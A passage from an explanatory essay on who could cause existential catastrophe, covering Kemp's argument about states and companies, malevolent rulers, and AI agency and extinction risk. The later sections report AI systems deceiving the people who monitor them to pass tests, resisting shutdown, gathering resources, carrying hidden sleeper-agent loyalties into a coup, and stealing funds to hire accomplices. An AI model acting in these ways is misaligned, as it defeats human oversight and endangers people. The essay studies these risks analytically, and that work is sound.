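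| Direct attack | Required | Extraordinary | Lower than on the other routes |
| Provoking others | Required | Very high | Substantial, since it needs a crisis |
| Spoiler attack | Depends on the target | Often modest | Very high |
| Systemic harm | Not required | From low to high | High, but less so for the largest attacks |

Capability and luck can partly substitute for each other. A crude assassination might start a war between great powers, but only in very unusual circumstances. A nuclear explosion in a major city could have worldwide effects in a wider range of circumstances, but very few groups could cause one. Kallenborn and Ackerman expect few terrorists to be directly motivated to attempt a spoiler attack, but they consider it "far more concerning" than a direct attack and potentially easier to carry out.

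Even so, Kallenborn and Ackerman conclude that the likelihood of terrorists causing existential harm by any of these routes is "extremely low", at least in the near to medium term. A direct attack would need expertise and resources far beyond those of a typical terrorist organisation, even one with a state sponsor. The other routes need rare events to coincide. They did not calculate a probability, and they acknowledge that direct evidence is impossible, because nobody would be left to study a successful attempt. Researchers can study failed attempts, but a plan that worked might look different.

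The verdict dates from 2023, before the trial of novices and Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5. Neither overturns it, because neither concerns a complete attack, let alone one that could kill everybody. The verdict applies only to terrorists and other non-state actors. A government could start a nuclear war by giving an order, but a terrorist group would have to deceive a government into starting one.

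## States, companies and rulers

Luke Kemp, who studies how societies collapse, argued in a 2021 article for BBC Future that a small number of governments, armed forces and companies create most of the danger of a catastrophe, probably without wanting one. He calls them "Agents of Doom", and thinks that researchers who concentrate on terrorists and lone attackers are mostly studying the wrong people. A notice from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge quotes his view that nuclear weapons, climate change and dangerous new technologies all have the same source: "secretive, unchecked, power".

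His argument has three main premises. Creating the worst human-made hazards takes enormous resources, since no individual can build a nuclear arsenal or measurably change the atmosphere through their lifestyle. Only a few organisations have such resources. Those organisations keep the profits from activities that put everyone at risk.

In a chapter of *The Era of Global Risk* (2023), Kemp adds that the producers of these dangers have fought attempts to reduce them. The fossil fuel industry, for example, paid scientists and set up fake community groups to confuse the public about climate research. Since the 1980s, Exxon has coordinated industry efforts to stop international climate policy. Kemp is hopeful because a few culprits should be easier to deal with than billions.

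None of this requires the people who run these organisations to want anybody dead, so the doomsday-button test would miss them.

### How concentrated the danger is

*Who shapes global risk*, which summarises Kemp's 2021 article, says that the United States and Russia hold almost 90 per cent of all nuclear weapons. This roughly matches the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimate that, in January 2025, the two countries had 10,636 of the 12,241 warheads held by the nine nuclear-armed states, or 87 per cent.

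A country's share of the world's warheads is a poor guide to its share of the risk. India and Pakistan together have about 3 per cent, but Xia and colleagues (2022, *Nature Food*) estimated that soot from a nuclear war between them could cause a famine that killed more than two billion people. Other scientists dispute how much soot would rise high enough to do this. If the estimate is even roughly right, the governments able to cause a catastrophe on this scale include more than the two with the largest arsenals, though still very few.

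Emissions can be attributed to a similarly small number of actors, but also to the many people who use the fuel. Kemp's chapter attributes over 75 per cent of cumulative national emissions to ten emitters. The think tank InfluenceMap has linked 36 companies to half of the carbon dioxide that fossil fuels and cement produced in 2023. Most of that carbon dioxide comes from customers' cars, boilers and power stations, so one tonne can count against both an oil company and a driver.

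Kemp also cites Oxfam's finding that the richest 10 per cent of people accounted for 52 per cent of emissions between 1990 and 2015. That is very unequal, but a tenth of humanity was more than 500 million people, too many to fit his description of a "small, powerful band".

*Who shapes global risk* names OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek as the biggest AI developers. The list should include Google, but the essay is right that few can afford to compete. Four companies planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, much of it in data centres, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

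The models spread more easily than the money. A few companies control the best systems, but anyone can download models some way behind them. In *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, gave the leader a score of 58 in September 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, the phone maker Xiaomi claimed 46.3 on the same index for one such downloadable model.

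*Who shapes global risk* also says that the American military could easily count as the largest contributor to global risk, partly because of its carbon dioxide emissions. The political scientist Neta Crawford estimated the military's greenhouse gas emissions at 59 million tonnes in 2017, less than 0.2 per cent of the world total. The claim therefore has to rest on the military's nuclear arsenal and weapons research.

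The premise about private profit and public risk fits pollution best. Kemp cites an estimate that coal power in the United States causes health costs worth 0.8 to 5.6 times the value it adds to the economy, and most of the people who fall ill are not the owners. The premise fits nuclear weapons less well. Arms manufacturers profit from them, but a president who starts a nuclear war lives in one of the most likely targets. If deterrence works, it also protects ordinary citizens.

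### Launch orders, leaks and arms races

Nuclear war is the clearest example of a catastrophe that a few powerful people could cause without wanting it. In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear strike and does not need the consent of the four key advisers. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president who wants to fire before incoming missiles land has only minutes to decide whether a warning is real.

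Requiring a second person to agree would make a mistaken launch less likely, but perhaps not by much, because both people would see the same data and listen to the same officers.

In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system mistook reflected sunlight for the launch of five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five. Petrov could not have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have doubted the warning anyway, so nobody knows how close the world came to war. But very few people were in a position to catch the error before it reached a leader with only minutes to decide whether to retaliate.

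State programmes can also cause disasters in peacetime. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union had already joined the treaty that bans biological weapons. Its officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military's responsibility only in 1992. The leak could not have caused a pandemic, because anthrax hardly ever spreads between people, but it is a good example of what Kemp means by secretive power. Like the hobbyists who worry Torres, the programme had no outside supervision, and it had far more dangerous material than a hobbyist would.

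Competition gives even cautious governments a reason to take such risks. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp traces the pattern back about 5,000 years. He uses "Goliath" for a society where one person or group dominates the rest through its ability to inflict violence. According to Wismayer's profile of Kemp, *Humanity's Endgame*, Goliaths grew where rulers could seize and store a resource such as grain, monopolise the best weapons, or stop people from leaving. When one city-state became warlike, its neighbours often turned to strongmen of their own for protection.

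Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke observe in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* that wars have always been able to ruin individual societies, but scientific progress has steadily made state militaries more destructive.

Kemp supports his history with a dataset of 300 states. He found that their risk of ending rises over their first 200 years and stays high afterwards. He thinks that today's interconnected global society will most likely destroy itself. His evidence is better for explaining how states compete than for predicting how the present order will end, because it includes no collapse of the kind he now fears. Past collapses were regional, and Kemp himself argues that ordinary people often came out of them healthier and freer.

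Kemp also believes that powerful people accept risks the public would refuse. He imagines 100 Americans chosen by lottery in 1945 to decide whether to test the first atomic bomb, knowing that some physicists had warned it might ignite the atmosphere. He told Wismayer that they would "almost certainly" have said no. Perhaps they would have, but a Gallup poll that August found that 85 per cent of Americans approved of dropping atomic bombs on Japanese cities. The poll didn't cover a risk to the whole world, so it doesn't refute him, but it suggests that the wartime public was not especially cautious about the new weapon.

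Several of these dangers could combine. In a scenario from *The Era of Global Risk*, set in 2075, NATO responds to a huge hurricane by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. This raises international tensions, and a nuclear war breaks out. The war causes a nuclear winter and disables the cooling system, so rapid warming follows the winter. A modified smallpox virus also spreads from a laboratory that its staff had to evacuate. The survivors never rebuild the cooling system, and the last of them eventually dies in New Zealand.

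Governments or large organisations are responsible for most of the important steps in Kemp's scenario, and none of them aims at extinction. Kemp presents the scenario as speculation. He adds that a more equal and cooperative world might have survived the same ecological conditions, so the scenario is as much about the structure of society as who holds power.

### Rulers with malevolent traits

Most of Kemp's argument would apply whoever was in charge. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) argues that the personality of the person in charge matters too. It focuses on four traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad. Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own ends. Narcissism is an inflated sense of self-importance with an excessive need for admiration. Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack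 of empathy and guilt, and sadism is pleasure in other people's suffering. The traits tend to occur together, and most people have them only mildly. Althaus and Baumann call people "malevolent" only if they have at least some of these traits to a very high degree.

Such people often crave power and fame, and their ruthlessness may help them win both. Althaus and Baumann think revolutions and political instability make this easier. Kemp similarly argues that Goliaths have always favoured people with the first three traits.

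If malevolent people do have an advantage in gaining power, they could be much more common among leaders than in the population. Suppose that 1 per cent of people are malevolent in this sense, and that they are ten times as likely as anyone else to become head of government. About 9 per cent of leaders would then be malevolent. The chance that at least one of the nine nuclear-armed states had such a leader would be about 58 per cent, compared with 9 per cent if malevolent people had no advantage. Both assumptions are invented for illustration, because nobody knows the real figures.

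The main historical cases are Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Stalin turned on former friends and gave detailed instructions for torturing his victims. Hitler had men hanged with piano wire for plotting to kill him in 1944 and, according to his minister Albert Speer, watched the film of the hangings repeatedly. The evidence that Mao enjoyed watching torture comes from a biography by Jung Chang and Jon Halliday, which many historians of China consider unreliable.

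None of the three seems to have wanted humanity to die out. Speer recalled that Hitler disliked the thought of an atomic bomb setting fire to the Earth while he ruled it. Such leaders are worrying because they might start wars, ignore warnings in a crisis or carry out threats that other people would only make.

Althaus and Baumann admit that a few terrible dictators prove little. Ideology or political instability may explain the atrocities better than personality does. Biographers may also look harder for cruelty in a leader who killed millions than in one who governed well. For comparison, Althaus and Baumann name leaders of autocratic systems who seemed less malevolent and did less harm, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. But people judge those leaders' characters partly by how they governed, so the comparison has the same flaw as the biographies.

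Althaus and Baumann cite a study of more ordinary leaders. Gallagher and Allen (2014) found that American presidents who scored higher on altruism were less likely to use military force. There have been so few presidents that one or two unusual ones could change this result.

Predicting which politicians will be dangerous is even harder. Most research on psychopaths uses prisoners, who were violent or impulsive enough to get caught. Someone equally callous but patient and self-controlled would be more dangerous in government and much less likely to appear in these studies. Such a person could also lie on a personality questionnaire.

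Althaus and Baumann are "only somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders increase broad dangers, such as wars between great powers, and call the evidence for this "fairly weak". 80,000 Hours' *Risks from malevolent actors* says only that such leaders "plausibly" make catastrophes more likely.

### Making tyranny permanent

A worldwide tyranny is an existential catastrophe only if it never ends, and that condition is very hard to meet. A regime with a 1 per cent chance of falling each year has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of falling would have to average no more than about 1 in 1.4 million.

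Tyrannies have ended because rulers died, foreign armies invaded or supporters changed sides. New technology might prevent all three. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an advanced AI that obeyed him and a way to copy his mind onto a computer, so that he never died. Nobody can copy a mind today, and perhaps nobody ever will, but a regime might not need to if AI could enforce the same rules under each new ruler. A world government would also face no foreign armies.

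A coup can also fail because soldiers disobey orders. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. If machines could do the work of soldiers and officials, a very small group, or even one person, might take over an established democracy.

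They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopted, and those systems would pass every test and then take part in a coup. Or a small group inside a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until nobody could stop the group.

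Nobody has staged such a coup, and the argument assumes AI that is better than people at a wide range of tasks. There is some experimental evidence that secret loyalties are possible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave when they encountered a particular trigger, and found that standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. A planned coup would be much harder to hide than a simple trigger, because it would have to escape the notice of many people over a long time.

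After a successful coup in one country, the plotters would still have to dominate other countries to create a permanent global tyranny, and some of those countries might have similar AI. A coup would therefore be most dangerous in a country whose AI was far ahead of everyone else's.

Cremer and Kemp warn that an authoritarian state could take over the mass surveillance that Bostrom proposes. A government able to watch everyone would be better at catching a lone attacker, but also at preventing its own removal.

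### What Kemp and Torres disagree about

Kemp and Torres differ mainly in the period they consider. Kemp describes who can cause a catastrophe now, while Torres is more concerned with who will be able to cause one if destructive technology becomes cheap. Kemp does not claim that oil companies want the world to end, and Torres does take states into account.

*Who shapes global risk* accepts that individuals may eventually gain access to some of these technologies. Kemp's first premise would then no longer hold for them, and weaker actors could become a likelier source of danger than powerful ones, as Sandberg and Nelson found in their model of biological attacks. The essay argues that a cheap and terrible weapon would still most likely come from an AI company, a biosecurity facility or a defence firm, whose investors might want to sell it. It therefore suggests asking who might build such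 a weapon as well as who might use it.

Another objection to Kemp is that blaming particular organisations can hide structural causes. If one oil company closed, its competitors would sell more oil. Kemp partly agrees, since in the chapter where he blames a "small, powerful band" he also says that risk arises from whole economic systems. Both claims can be true if powerful organisations help to write the rules under which everyone competes. His case against the oil companies is therefore stronger when it concerns their campaign against climate policy than when it concerns their oil production. They chose to run that campaign, and it may have delayed action by years, whereas a competitor might have pumped much of the same oil.

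Part of the disagreement is moral and would remain even if everyone agreed on the facts. Kemp asks who bears most responsibility, which depends on what people ought to have done as well as on what they caused. Suppose a lone biologist starts a pandemic with the help of an AI system. The company that made the system had released it without proper tests, and the government had refused to regulate it. The biologist wanted the deaths, but the company and the government could each have prevented them.

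A case like this one supports Torres's proposal to combine the two approaches. Nuclear war in the next few years is different, because only governments have the weapons. Someone trying to prevent it would learn more from studying launch procedures and relations between rival governments than from reading the manifestos of people who want to kill everyone.

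## Non-human agents: artificial intelligence and extraterrestrials

In 2016, Torres put superintelligence first on a list of dangerous agents, ahead of terrorists and rogue states, and complained that other researchers usually treat it as a dangerous technology. Torres argued that a machine at least as intelligent as a human would make its own decisions in pursuit of its own goals, and had written in an earlier sketch that such a machine would have as much agency as a person even if it were not conscious. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, need someone to fire them, and most AI systems still need someone to tell them what to do.

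If someone deliberately programmed a superintelligence to be hostile, Torres would count both the programmer and the superintelligence as agential risks, even though only the AI would do the killing.

### Between tool and agent

Human-level intelligence is an odd threshold for counting an AI system as an agent, because a system can be very intelligent without doing much on its own. A chatbot might answer questions as well as an expert but do nothing until someone asks another, while a much less intelligent system might act by itself all day.

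In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that make up agency, rather than setting a single threshold: representing the world, having goals, estimating how good an action's results would be, choosing between actions, planning, learning from surprises, and doing all this without outside control. Each capacity comes in degrees, so every agent has an "agential profile". A sponge larva can swim towards light, dodge a threat and find somewhere to settle on a reef, but it cannot plan. Chai and Railton are willing to call it an agent, along with a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room, as long as the limits of both are kept in mind.

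Crook's *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems* takes a similar approach, using eight dimensions of agency. The main example is a video recommendation system trained to maximise viewing time. Crook rates it highly for pursuing a goal and for having parts that work together, and fairly highly for learning and flexibility. It rates lower on autonomy, because it acts only when a user opens the site, and on coordinating its actions over long periods. It has almost no ability to reflect on its goals and virtually no body.

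This combination matters because people recognise agents mainly by their bodies, movements and persistence over time. The traits that make an agent hard to deal with are partly different, and include how well it learns, adapts and pursues its goal. People who are wary of a growling dog may therefore not be wary of a list of videos. Crook calls a system "adversarial" to a person if it behaves as though it were maximising something that depends on the person acting against their own considered goals. For example, a video system's score rises when someone who meant to go to bed at eleven is still watching at two. The system can be adversarial in this sense even if it has no information about when the person wanted to sleep and its developers intended no harm.

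The example of a video recommender shows that a machine's goal can conflict with a person's without hostility on either side. However, Crook is concerned with harms such as digital addiction, and a video recommender cannot take over the world.

Newer AI agents, by contrast, can search for information, write and run programs, and carry out plans with many steps. Chai and Railton observe that people still set most of these systems' final goals, while the systems choose many of the steps in between. For example, a passenger tells a driverless car where to go but could not specify every turn of the wheel. By this standard, present systems are partial agents, and the change from tool to agent is gradual.

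An AI system's character matters even if the system chooses only how to carry out its instructions. If two systems receive the same instructions and only one breaks the law to follow them, the instructions alone cannot explain the crime. The forum post *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* therefore treats "agentic" risk, which arises when a system's goals differ from its operators', as separate from misuse, accidents and structural causes. Chai and Railton, however, think the greatest threat for now may be how humans design, train, use and misuse AI.

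### Almost any goal

Two arguments support the worry that a very capable AI system would be dangerous. The first, which Bostrom named the "orthogonality thesis", is that intelligence is compatible with almost any goal. Torres defines intelligence as the ability to find the means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Under that definition, a brilliant machine could devote itself to making paperclips, or believe that God wants it to rid the Earth of people.

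A goal that sounds kind can be just as dangerous if a machine follows its programmers' literal instructions rather than their intent. In Torres's examples, a machine programmed to end human sadness might kill everyone, since nobody would be left to be sad. One programmed to make people smile might fix electrodes to their faces, and one programmed to make them happy might stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains until they could do nothing else. In the last case, humanity would survive but lose nearly all its potential.

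One objection is that the thesis is true only because of its definition of intelligence. Some philosophers think that anyone who fully understood why cruelty is wrong would be moved to avoid it. If they are right, a sufficiently intelligent machine might reason its way to decent goals. But this requires that moral truths exist, that the machine would discover them, and that knowing them would change what it does. Many people do things they know are wrong. A machine might also become dangerous long before it arrived at decent goals.

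A better objection is that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, not what is likely. A superintelligent paperclip-maker could exist, but it doesn't follow that anyone will build one. Developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for being helpful, so the systems' goals are not drawn at random from all conceivable goals. Chai and Railton are less reassured, because humans inherited social instincts that helped their ancestors cooperate and survive, whereas AI agents have to acquire any concern for others through training. Whether training can reliably produce that concern is an empirical question that the thesis does not settle.

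### Staying switched on

The second argument, "instrumental convergence", is that some things are useful for almost any goal. A machine can't pursue its goal while it is switched off, and it can usually achieve more with more money, energy and computers. It might therefore resist being switched off and try to acquire resources even if nobody had given it either aim. Chai and Railton include both among the risks of letting AI agents form their own sub-goals, along with deceiving the people who monitor them.

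A toy example shows why the argument covers so many goals. Suppose the world can end up in ten different states. Switching the machine off always leads to the first state, but if the machine keeps running, it can bring about any of the other nine. If the machine's goal is to reach one of the ten states, picked at random, there is a nine in ten chance that it can achieve that goal only by staying on.

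The example also shows the argument's weaknesses. Nobody gives a machine its goal at random, and developers might succeed in training a system to prefer being off whenever its operators want it off. The result also depends on how one counts the states. A machine with a small task, such as booking a train ticket, has little to gain from controlling the world's energy supply, and trying to seize it would risk the booking. The argument is strongest for systems with large, open-ended goals and a realistic chance of seizing control without being stopped.

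Together, the two arguments imply that a machine could destroy humanity without hating people or wanting them extinct. People have driven other species to extinction by clearing forests for farmland, usually without ill will towards the animals. A powerful machine might treat people similarly if they stood in its way or used something it needed.

This changes what the doomsday-button test reveals. A human who presses the button has to want everyone dead and accept dying too. A paperclip-making machine might press it only because the world would then contain more paperclips, and might not press it if doing so used up steel it could make into paperclips.

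Speed would make such a machine harder to stop. Torres cites a calculation by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that a brain running a million times faster than a human one would do a year of thinking every 31 seconds. However, much of the machine's work would not speed up with its thinking. Factories would still take time to build, and experiments on living things could run no faster than the biological processes involved.

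Torres points out that intelligence has not saved our species from blunders, which implies that even a friendly superintelligence could cause a catastrophe by mistake. Human history is weak evidence for this, because we are only one species and many of our blunders came from millions of people failing to coordinate, a problem a single machine might not have. But one serious mistake by a very powerful agent could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

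### Deception in present systems

Existing systems do one thing the argument predicts. Chai and Railton report that language models have responded to monitoring by producing misleading information that helps them seem to pass tests. They say this is no accident, and that it lets the models avoid possible constraints on pursuing their goals.

This behaviour fits the instrumental convergence argument fairly well, since passing a test is useful to a system with almost any goal. A system that secretly wanted to hurt people would have a reason to fool its examiners, but so would one that only wanted a high score. So although the behaviour is good evidence that AI systems sometimes mislead their supervisors, it reveals very little about their goals, including whether they wish to harm humanity.

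According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a machine that cheats on a test could do far more damage without acquiring a new motive. The same disregard for limits would be enough if the machine had a larger goal and much greater abilities. People do not make the same inference about a student who cheats in an exam, or treat the cheating as evidence that the student might one day cause human extinction.

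### Limits that might not bind a machine

Several things that protect humanity from human attackers might not protect it from a machine. The most basic is that a human attacker who kills everyone dies too. A machine could outlive its victims, but present systems could not survive long without people, who supply their data centres with electricity, repairs and spare parts. Robots cannot yet take over this work. Chai and Railton note that AI agents with bodies are still mostly in research and early use.

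This dependence gives an AI system a reason to keep people alive only if the system cares about continuing to exist and understands what that requires. A system that could achieve its goal in an afternoon might have no such reason. Even a far-sighted system would lose this reason once machines could maintain themselves.

Human attackers usually need a habitable Earth, at least if they hope to survive, as the members of RISE did, or to save the rest of nature. An AI system needs no food or clean air, so a failed harvest or a poisoned atmosphere would not harm it directly. It would still need power and cooling for its computers. At present it would also need human technicians, so today's systems depend indirectly on a habitable planet.

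A human who wants to end the world also has to persuade others to help, and very few people are willing. If one copy of an AI model is willing, however, the other copies may well be too, because they have the same training. They might still behave differently when they have different tasks or information.

Chai and Railton cite research in which AI agents learned to cooperate and divide up work without anyone programming them to, so present systems may already escape part of this limit online. For physical work they would need people, whom they might deceive or pay. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, suggests that an AI system could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and use it to hire people. Small jobs might not reveal their purpose, but a long plan would need many of them,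 and each would give somebody a chance to notice the plan.

Finally, **a human attacker cannot be copied**, so the threat from one person can end with an arrest or a death. An AI system can have thousands of copies in different places, and deleting one does not affect the rest. Present systems escape this human limit more clearly than the others, since companies routinely run many copies of a model at once. However, a copy would need the model's files and powerful computers to survive outside its company's control. Copies also share weaknesses, so a method that detects or disables one may work on all of them.

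It is unclear whether a world with many AI agents would be safer than a world with one. The forum post *The map of agents which may create x-risks* describes a scenario in which the number of dangerous agents grows as technology spreads, from a few superpowers to millions of people with home laboratories. In the end, only a superintelligent AI is left. Chai and Railton think other AI agents would have the same reason as humans to prevent one AI from dominating, because it would threaten their goals too.

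That is a fair point if the machines want different things and are similarly powerful. People are less protected if the machines can reach an agreement that excludes them, and Chai and Railton acknowledge that AI agents might cooperate in ways that push humans aside.

### Could AI kill everyone?

In 2025 researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether AI could cause human extinction if it tried, leaving aside whether it would try. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. They hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to the species, because people are too numerous, adaptable and spread out.

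The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) describes the work as three simulations. Vermeer describes something more like a feasibility study, in which the team worked out whether an AI system could use each of three familiar dangers to kill everyone. The table separates the two versions of the climate scenario.

| Route | Could it kill everyone? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
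| Nuclear war | Probably not | Even the world's 12,000 or so warheads could not reach everyone or contaminate all farmland |
| Engineered disease | Plausibly | Some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them |
| Ordinary global warming | No | People could move to cooler places, even the poles |
| Much stronger greenhouse gases | Yes, in large enough amounts | The AI would have to organise production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it |

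Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases, less than the world's annual plastic production, could heat the Earth until no refuge remained. The gases would stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. A terrorist group could hardly build an industry of that size in secret, and a government would have no reason to build one. This method is a plausible choice only for an agent that does not need a habitable planet.

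The team concluded that an AI system would need four things to succeed:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would need control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. It would have to persuade people to help, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep operating without human support, because finishing off the survivors would take further work after society collapsed.

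The last two conditions closely match the limits on accomplices and on dying with one's victims. Current systems do not meet the fourth condition because they still depend on people for electricity and repairs. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create a system that does, perhaps unintentionally, and notes that developers have already seen AI systems capable of scheming and deception. He concludes that extinction by AI would be immensely difficult but not impossible.

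The first condition, intent, conflicts with the argument that harm needs no wish for extinction. Vermeer says that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident, but a machine might change the atmosphere to suit its factories and kill everyone as a side effect. RAND's condition is reasonable for an AI system that has to outwit a functioning society, since hunting down isolated survivors would probably require deliberate effort. It is less convincing for a machine that already controls the world's industry. However, such a machine would already have met the second and fourth conditions, so causing extinction would not be easy even without the first.

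The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND studied the wrong stage of the process. Conquerors rarely kill everyone. In May 1940, the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI system that gained control by killing a similarly small share of humanity could then take as long as it liked to kill the rest, or order some people to kill others.

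The Dutch example makes the conquest look easier than it was, because the German army had already invaded and the figure leaves out the soldiers who died in several days of fighting. But the broader point is sound, and it matters more under Bostrom's definition than it did to RAND, because a permanent loss of control over the future could be an existential catastrophe even if the AI never killed the survivors. A commenter on the Observatory's post defends RAND by pointing out that it deliberately left that possibility out.

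The Observatory also asks why a superintelligence would limit itself to three methods that human researchers had thought of. Torres makes a similar argument by comparing humans to chipmunks, which cannot understand the stock market however hard they try. A machine with a different kind of mind might understand things that humans never could, and its actions might look like magic to us.

No study could refute this, because someone could always reply that a superintelligence would get round any obstacle the researchers found. The commenter who defended RAND's scope also asks the Observatory for a strategy that RAND had overlooked. The Observatory admits that its alternative is speculative and that calculation can do little to prove or disprove it. RAND's findings are therefore best read as an estimate of how hard extinction would be by known means, and they cannot show the limits of what an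 unknown kind of mind might do.

### Extraterrestrials

Torres's definition of an agent does not mention humans or the Earth, so a hostile alien civilisation fits it. But in 2016 Torres listed accidental contact with hostile aliens among the by-products of human activity, alongside accidents at particle accelerators. According to *Who shapes global risk*, Torres moved "belligerent extraterrestrials" to the agents in later papers, next to superintelligence. Both choices make sense, because humans would have attracted the aliens' attention by mistake, but the aliens would have decided to attack.

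An alien attacker would also face none of the limits on human attackers. It would not die with humanity, need a habitable Earth or have to recruit humans.

The practical dispute is about "active SETI", which means sending messages to other stars as well as listening for signals. In 1974, astronomers used the Arecibo radio telescope in Puerto Rico to send a short message towards a star cluster about 25,000 light years away. No reply could arrive for around 50,000 years, but later senders have aimed at much nearer stars.

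*A Game of Stars* (2018) uses game theory to argue that contact is an underestimated existential risk. Two civilisations that cannot communicate properly may fall into a "Hobbesian trap", in which each attacks because it fears the other will attack first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side scores 10 if neither strikes. A side that strikes first against a peaceful neighbour scores 5, and its victim scores −100. If both strike, each scores −20. Peace is the best outcome for both, but a civilisation that puts the chance of being attacked at more than about 6 per cent does better on average by striking. With no way to reassure each other, both might strike.

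For this reason, *A Game of Stars* suggests that spreading the location of another civilisation would be dangerous, since anyone who knew it could contact that civilisation fairly easily.

Supporters of sending messages, such as the astronomer Seth Shostak, reply that it is too late to hide, because radio, television and radar signals have been leaking into space for decades and a civilisation capable of interstellar travel could probably detect them. The trap also works best when both sides can strike. Humanity cannot attack another star system, so a cautious neighbour would have to fear what humans might become able to do later, which is possible but makes an immediate attack harder to explain.

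Even if no extraterrestrials exist, their absence is evidence about existential risk. Turchin and Denkenberger (2018), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, discuss the "Great Filter", whatever stops most lifeless planets from producing a civilisation that others can see. If humanity has already passed the filter, they argue, it may have been a natural catastrophe that periodically sterilises planets, such as a gamma-ray burst, and we should assign such events a higher probability than is usual. If the filter still lies ahead, civilisations like ours may tend to destroy themselves.

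Nobody has observed extraterrestrials, so there are no manifestos or past attacks from which to estimate what they would want. The orthogonality thesis implies that their intelligence would reveal little about their goals. Instrumental convergence suggests that they might want resources, but they could probably find plenty of matter and energy much closer to home. Rakić and Katić (2025), in *Extraterrestrial and Other to Humans Unobservable and Incomprehensible Forms of Cognition*, ask whether minds whose thinking and morality humans could not understand at all would be an existential risk or an existential opportunity, but there is no evidence on which to base an answer.

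## How prevention depends on the actor

Nobody can threaten, screen or bargain with an asteroid, and aliens with unknown aims would be nearly as hard to influence. Governments have more ways to influence human actors. They can threaten to punish them, keep dangerous technology away from them, monitor them, or make harmful choices less profitable. People can also prepare to survive the damage, whatever its cause. The table gives a rough judgement of how well each measure suits each source of danger.

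| Source of danger | Deterrence | Restricting access | Watching or screening | Changing incentives | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who wants everyone dead | Poor | Good if the tool is scarce | Fair, for staff with access | Poor | Good |
| Cult that expects to survive | Fair | Good if the tool is scarce | Good, since groups leave traces | Poor | Good |
| Careless expert | Fair | Good | Good | Good | Good |
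| Government | Usually good | Poor once it can build the weapon | Good if it admits inspectors | Good | Fair |
| Billions of ordinary emitters | Fair | Poor | Rarely needed | Good | Fair |
| Advanced AI system | Depends on its goals | Good while people control the computers | Good unless it deceives them | Depends on its goals | Poor if it hunts survivors |
| Natural hazard | None | None | Early warning only | None | Good |

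### Threats and incentives

Deterrence only works on an agent that fears losing something, as most governments do. By the mid-1960s both superpowers could expect to strike back after a nuclear attack, largely because missile submarines were so hard to find. Bostrom reports that nuclear strategists widely credit this with making the Cold War more stable. But a measure against deliberate attack can make error more likely. For a time the United States had kept some of its nuclear bombers constantly in the air, which made retaliation more certain but increased the risk of an accidental or unauthorised attack.

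Threats of punishment have little effect on a person who is willing to die along with everyone else. Bostrom thinks deterrence would fail against the apocalyptic residual, the few people who would destroy civilisation whatever happened to them, even if the police were certain to catch them all. And if an attack did cause extinction, nobody would be left to punish the attacker. But such people want to succeed, so good defences might discourage them even if they don't fear prison. The threat of punishment may also deter the people they depend on, such as a supplier who only wants money or a government that is considering sponsoring them.

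Incentives work best on people with ordinary motives. When many people each do a little damage to save money, a fine can deter them, while appeals to altruism would barely help. If a harmful action saves 3 per cent of a person's income and the average fine is 4 per cent, even a selfish person will avoid it. The authorities also don't have to stop every offender, as they would if any one of them could release a disease capable of killing billions. Bostrom points out that dangerous emissions take time to build up, so governments can penalise polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape.

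The incentives of states are harder to change because no authority stands above them. Bostrom estimates that the world spent well over $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War. The superpowers could have saved much of that money and made themselves safer by disarming together, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

An AI system might respond to threats and rewards as long as they affected its goals. For example, it might obey people to avoid being switched off, then stop obeying once nobody could switch it off. Its good behaviour under threat would then be weak evidence of how it would behave without the threat.

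### Keeping the tools scarce

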